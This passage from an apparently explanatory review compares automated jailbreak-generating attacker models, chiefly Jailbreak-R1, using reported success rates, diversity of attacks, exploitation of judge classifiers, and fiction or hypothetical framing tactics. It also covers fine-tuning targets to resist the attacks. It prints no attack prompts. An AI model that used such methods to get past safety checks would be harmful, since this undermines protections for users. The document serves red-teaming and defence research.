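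Zero trained with the same pool of goals and the same judge as the full model, so its results are a further check on both problems. It beat AutoDAN-Turbo by only 3.6 points on average and lost to it on Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that these advantages alone were not enough for a large lead. They could still have helped the full model more, since an attacker that starts with a wider range of prompts has more chances to find the judge's mistakes. Neither problem readily explains the diversity scores, which don't depend on the judge's verdicts.

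### Limits the authors acknowledge

Guo and colleagues do not discuss the shared goals or the shared judge among their limitations. They acknowledge that Jailbreak-R1 attacks with a single message and, unlike PAIR and TAP, cannot adjust to the target's reply. Training is also slow and takes a lot of compute, because the target and two judging models run alongside the attacker. The low compute they report for Jailbreak-R1 covers only attacks made after training, which use a small model and short prompts.

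They also concede that safety classifiers can easily detect Jailbreak-R1's prompts, which disguise a request through its wording and framing. This limits what the success rates imply for deployed products, since a product that screens incoming messages may block a prompt that would work on the model alone. HarmBench's main comparisons test models without separate filters, although Mazeika and colleagues call filtering the most widely used defence in practice.

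## How Jailbreak-R1 did in other groups' tests in 2026

In 2026, three groups each compared the released Jailbreak-R1 model with an attacker of their own. It succeeded far less often than in Guo and colleagues' tests, but its successful attacks rarely repeated one another. Much of the drop is probably due to a difference in the number of attempts per goal. All the targets were small models or dated from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how Jailbreak-R1 would do against the leading models of late 2026.

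### One attempt per goal

Feng, Liu and colleagues (*SEMA*, 2026) and He, Wen and colleagues (*Not All Turns Matter*, 2026) trained attackers that spread a harmful request over several messages. Both groups also tested Jailbreak-R1, giving it one attempt at each goal. In Feng and colleagues' test, its success rate over three targets averaged 18.1% on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and 22.4% on HarmBench. In He and colleagues' test, it averaged 25.8% over three targets and three lists of goals (HarmBench, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak).

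The table gives the HarmBench results. Both groups used 159 standard goals and HarmBench's own classifier as judge.

| Target | Feng and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not tested | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.1% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.7% | 2.5% |

The groups got different results on both shared targets. He and colleagues counted 20 more successes on Llama-3.1-8B and 13 fewer on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Chance is unlikely to produce gaps that large, so the groups probably ran the attacker or the targets differently. A one-attempt score for Jailbreak-R1 can therefore be off by about ten percentage points even with the same goals and judge.

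Both groups' own attackers did much better, averaging 75.0% on HarmBench for SEMA and up to 87.1% over all three lists for He and colleagues' method. These comparisons are uneven because both attackers use a conversation, which gives them more opportunity than a single message. But Jailbreak-R1 also trailed some single-message methods. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text added to the harmful request, averaged 55.1% on HarmBench in Feng and colleagues' test. AutoDAN-Turbo, which Guo and colleagues had ranked below Jailbreak-R1, averaged 40.9% in He and colleagues' test.

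One possible reason for the reversal is that AutoDAN-Turbo revises its prompts after seeing the target's replies, so one attempt may involve many queries. Another is that scoring a single attempt gives no credit for variety, and an attacker that varies its prompts will often send one weaker than its best. Neither reason explains much about the results on gpt-oss-20b, where AutoDAN-Turbo, PAIR and Jailbreak-R1 all succeeded on less than 6% of the goals in every list.

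Results from He and colleagues allow a rough check on whether Jailbreak-R1 benefits from having HarmBench goals in its training pool. PAIR involves no training, so its scores are a guide to how hard each list of goals is. Averaged over the three targets, Jailbreak-R1 beat PAIR by 3 percentage points on HarmBench, 6 on JailbreakBench and 8 on WildJailbreak. The lead was smallest on HarmBench, which suggests that familiarity with its goals didn't help much, unless the pool also contained goals from the other lists.

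Feng and colleagues rescored the HarmBench attacks on gpt-oss-20b with a second judge, and Jailbreak-R1's successes fell from 17 goals to 2. The drop could mean that Jailbreak-R1 had learned to exploit the HarmBench classifier's mistakes. But FlipAttack is hand-written and involves no training, and its success rate fell just as steeply, from 29.6% to 3.1%, so the second judge may simply be stricter.

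### How far extra attempts go

Guo and colleagues reported 87.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, against 45.9% in He and colleagues' test. The original test allowed five attempts per goal. If every goal had a 45.9% chance of success on each attempt, the share of goals solved within five would be

1 − (1 − 0.459)⁵ = 95%

That is more than the original figure, so the larger budget could explain the whole gap. If the goals were all equally hard, even a 34% chance of success per attempt would produce 87.5%.

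The 95% is an upper limit because some goals are harder than others, which can only lower the result for a given average success rate. If an attacker always succeeded on some goals and never on the rest, for example, five attempts would do no better than one.

Feng and colleagues' results show that some goals are much harder for Jailbreak-R1 than others. Against GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench, its success rate rose from 15.1% with one attempt to 93.5% with fifty, which left about ten of the 159 goals unsolved. If every goal had a 15.1% chance per attempt, fifty attempts would fail on fewer than one goal in 3,000. The results roughly fit a hypothetical mix in which a tenth of the goals have a 1% chance per attempt and the rest have a 16.7% chance. The average chance per attempt is still about 15%, but fifty attempts solve 94% of the goals, and nearly all the failures are in the hard tenth.

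Jailbreak-R1's prompts that had worked against Qwen2.5-3B also worked against GPT-4.1-mini 26.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% for all its prompts. Evidently, some goals are easier to achieve than others on both models, or some prompts are more effective on both.

The rise to 93.5% is also evidence that Jailbreak-R1's prompts varied in useful ways, because repeating the same prompt for each goal could have helped only through randomness in the target's replies. But Jailbreak-R1 used fifty attempts to reach that rate. SEMA reached 96.8% with five, although each of its attempts can take several messages.

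More attempts would help less against a target as resistant as gpt-oss-20b. At the 2.5% success rate that He and colleagues measured, five attempts would succeed on at most 12% of goals. Neither group repeated the five-attempt test on Qwen2.5-7B, so the number of attempts is only the most likely explanation for the gap there.

### Three generations on one target

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) compares plain reinforcement learning, the curiosity-driven method and Jailbreak-R1 on the same small target, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and the target answered each prompt five times. A prompt counted as successful if Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, gave its replies an average harmfulness score above 0.5. The researchers then grouped successful prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and counted the groups.

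Their own method, Stable-GFN, changes the GFlowNet training that Lee and colleagues had used. The usual way of making each prompt's probability proportional to its reward requires an estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. That total is hard to estimate, and errors in it make training unstable. Stable-GFN avoids it by comparing prompts in pairs:

π(y₁) ÷ π(y₂) = R(y₁) ÷ R(y₂)

Here π(y) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt y, and R(y) is the prompt's reward. The total does not appear, so nobody has to estimate it. Training also skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise, and gives no reward for gibberish.

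The table shows averages over three runs. The last column divides the 1,024 prompts by the number of distinct successes.

| Attacker | Successful prompts | Distinct successes | Prompts per distinct success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 | 341 |
| Curiosity-driven | 36.8% | 4 | 256 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 58 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 14 |
| Stable-GFN | 92.6% | 134 | 8 |

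About 75 of Jailbreak-R1's prompts succeeded (7.4%), and they formed about 75 groups, so nearly every success was distinct. Plain reinforcement learning had about 939 successes, which formed only three groups. The curiosity-driven attacker's successes formed four groups, but that count differed by about three from run to run, so it was no more varied than plain reinforcement learning. Jailbreak-R1 was therefore far more productive than either for a developer looking for different weaknesses, even though 93% of its prompts failed. A longer run would probably have found more groups, because its successes had hardly begun to repeat.

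Other measures of variety mostly gave the same result. Jailbreak-R1 had the lowest self-BLEU (0.07, against 0.64 for Stable-GFN and 0.98 for the GFlowNet), and its successes covered seven categories of harm, as many as Stable-GFN's. One grouping method, HDBSCAN, found only 8 groups among 79 Jailbreak-R1 successes, compared with 78 for the main method. HDBSCAN counts dense clusters of similar prompts and leaves out isolated ones, so a low count is expected when successes are few and scattered.

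The comparison of success rates is less fair because the other four attackers in the table were trained against this target, with Llama Guard 3 supplying the reward. The researchers ran Jailbreak-R1 as released because retraining it would have cost too much, and they caution against comparing it directly with the others. They credit its results on other models to training against eight targets, but eight is the number of models Guo and colleagues tested it on. The paper also gives inconsistent results for Rainbow Teaming, which searches a grid of preset topics and styles. It lists a 66% success rate in one place but counts 38 successes, or under 4%, in another.

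A fairer test uses targets that Stable-GFN had not trained against either. On Gemma 3 4B, Jailbreak-R1 found 31 distinct successes and Stable-GFN found 35. On Llama 3.2 3B, they found 46 and 52. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. But Stable-GFN was well ahead on Qwen3-4B, with 37 to Jailbreak-R1's 16, and on gpt-oss-20b, with 90 to 32. So the lack of retraining explains only part of Jailbreak-R1's deficit.

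It is also unclear how much of the variety came from Jailbreak-R1 and how much from the goals it was given. It needs a goal for each prompt, while the other trained attackers could choose any harmful subject. The paper describes a fixed instruction for all attackers and a "default prompt" for Jailbreak-R1, but doesn't explain which goals Jailbreak-R1 received. In Song and colleagues' tests, the average similarity between prompts with different goals was far below the 0.7 cut-off. If the researchers gave Jailbreak-R1 many different goals, prompts using the same trick could therefore count as distinct because their subjects differed.

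### Using the attacks to train a defence

Developers look for varied attacks partly to train models to resist them. *Stable-GFlowNet* tests this by fine-tuning copies of the target, each to refuse one method's attacks, then running the other methods against each copy. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

| Target fine-tuned on attacks from | Plain reinforcement learning | Jailbreak-R1 | GFlowNet | Stable-GFN |
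|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 91.7% | 7.4% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 19.9% | 56.3% |
| GFlowNet | 0.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Stable-GFN | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Plain reinforcement learning ranked first against the original target but had almost no successes once the target had learned to refuse some attacks, whichever attacks those were. Mode collapse is a problem in practice because an attacker model that relies on a few kinds of attack can score well but fails once the developer blocks them.

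Jailbreak-R1's attacks helped protect the target against every method, but less well than the GFlowNet's, which were far less varied. This may be because Jailbreak-R1 supplied only about 75 successful attacks, which the researchers copied until they had around 900, while the GFlowNet had over 900 of its own. The GFlowNet and Stable-GFN also started from the same small model and trained against the same target, so their attacks were probably more alike. The test therefore shows only that a small varied set of attacks can protect less well than a large repetitive one, not that variety is unhelpful.

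### Whether a diversity reward helps in general

None of these tests isolates the effect of Jailbreak-R1's diversity reward, because the attackers also differ in size, starting data and training targets. Tava's two studies, both from November 2026, show more clearly what happens without such a reward. Both measure variety as the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same goal.

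Part of the 37% to 39% loss of variety in the first study arose because the attackers' prompts had grown longer, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the loss was still 28% to 32%. The range of tactics also narrowed, with requests framed as fiction or a hypothetical rising from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end.

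The follow-up study changes one part of the training at a time to find out why the attacks become less varied. In the original set-up, the target also trained, learning to refuse successful attacks. When Tava kept the target fixed, the attacker lost variety sooner, keeping 0.50 of it after 12 rounds of attacker training, against 0.89 with a changing target. After 24 rounds the two were almost level, at 0.52 and 0.55. Halving the attacker's learning rate also slowed the loss, leaving 0.71. Jailbreak-R1 faced a changing target as well, moving from weaker copies to stronger ones. If Tava's result carries over, this may have delayed the loss of variety without preventing it.

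From the first update onwards, the successful prompts were more alike than the prompts as a whole, so rewarding only success narrows the attacker's range with each update. GRPO's extra weight on lone successes does not seem to be the main cause of this narrowing. Groups with only one success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive training signal at first and 2% to 8% by the end, yet variety kept falling. Tava concludes that the narrowing probably starts with the success-only reward. That is plausible, but Tava ran each set-up only once and suggests a diversity reward without testing one.

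In the follow-up study, 83% to 88% of prompts shared one four-word opening late in training with a changing target. A measure of overlap in three-word phrases barely changed, because prompts for the same goal shared few such phrases even before training. Self-BLEU, half of Jailbreak-R1's diversity measure, also compares short runs of words and might miss a similar change.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an NVIDIA study published in April 2026, tests a diversity reward directly. The researchers collected attacks from the attacker model before training, then rewarded it during training for writing different ones. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the reward increased variety and success on unfamiliar goals but slightly reduced success on familiar ones. The collapse happened with Gemma 3 12B as the target, when they added the same reward to the settings that had worked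 best without it. They had given success and diversity equal weight and think further tuning might fix the problem, but they lacked the computing power to try.

The form of the variety reward may partly explain the poor results. It seems to have applied to failed attacks as well as successful ones, and Song and colleagues found that rewarding variety in failed attacks sharply reduced success. It also compared new attacks with a fixed set, so an attacker could earn it by moving all its prompts to the same new idea. Jailbreak-R1's reward avoids that flaw by comparing prompts within each group. Even in the run that went well, the NVIDIA researchers could not identify anything new when they read the attacks, although the similarity scores had improved.
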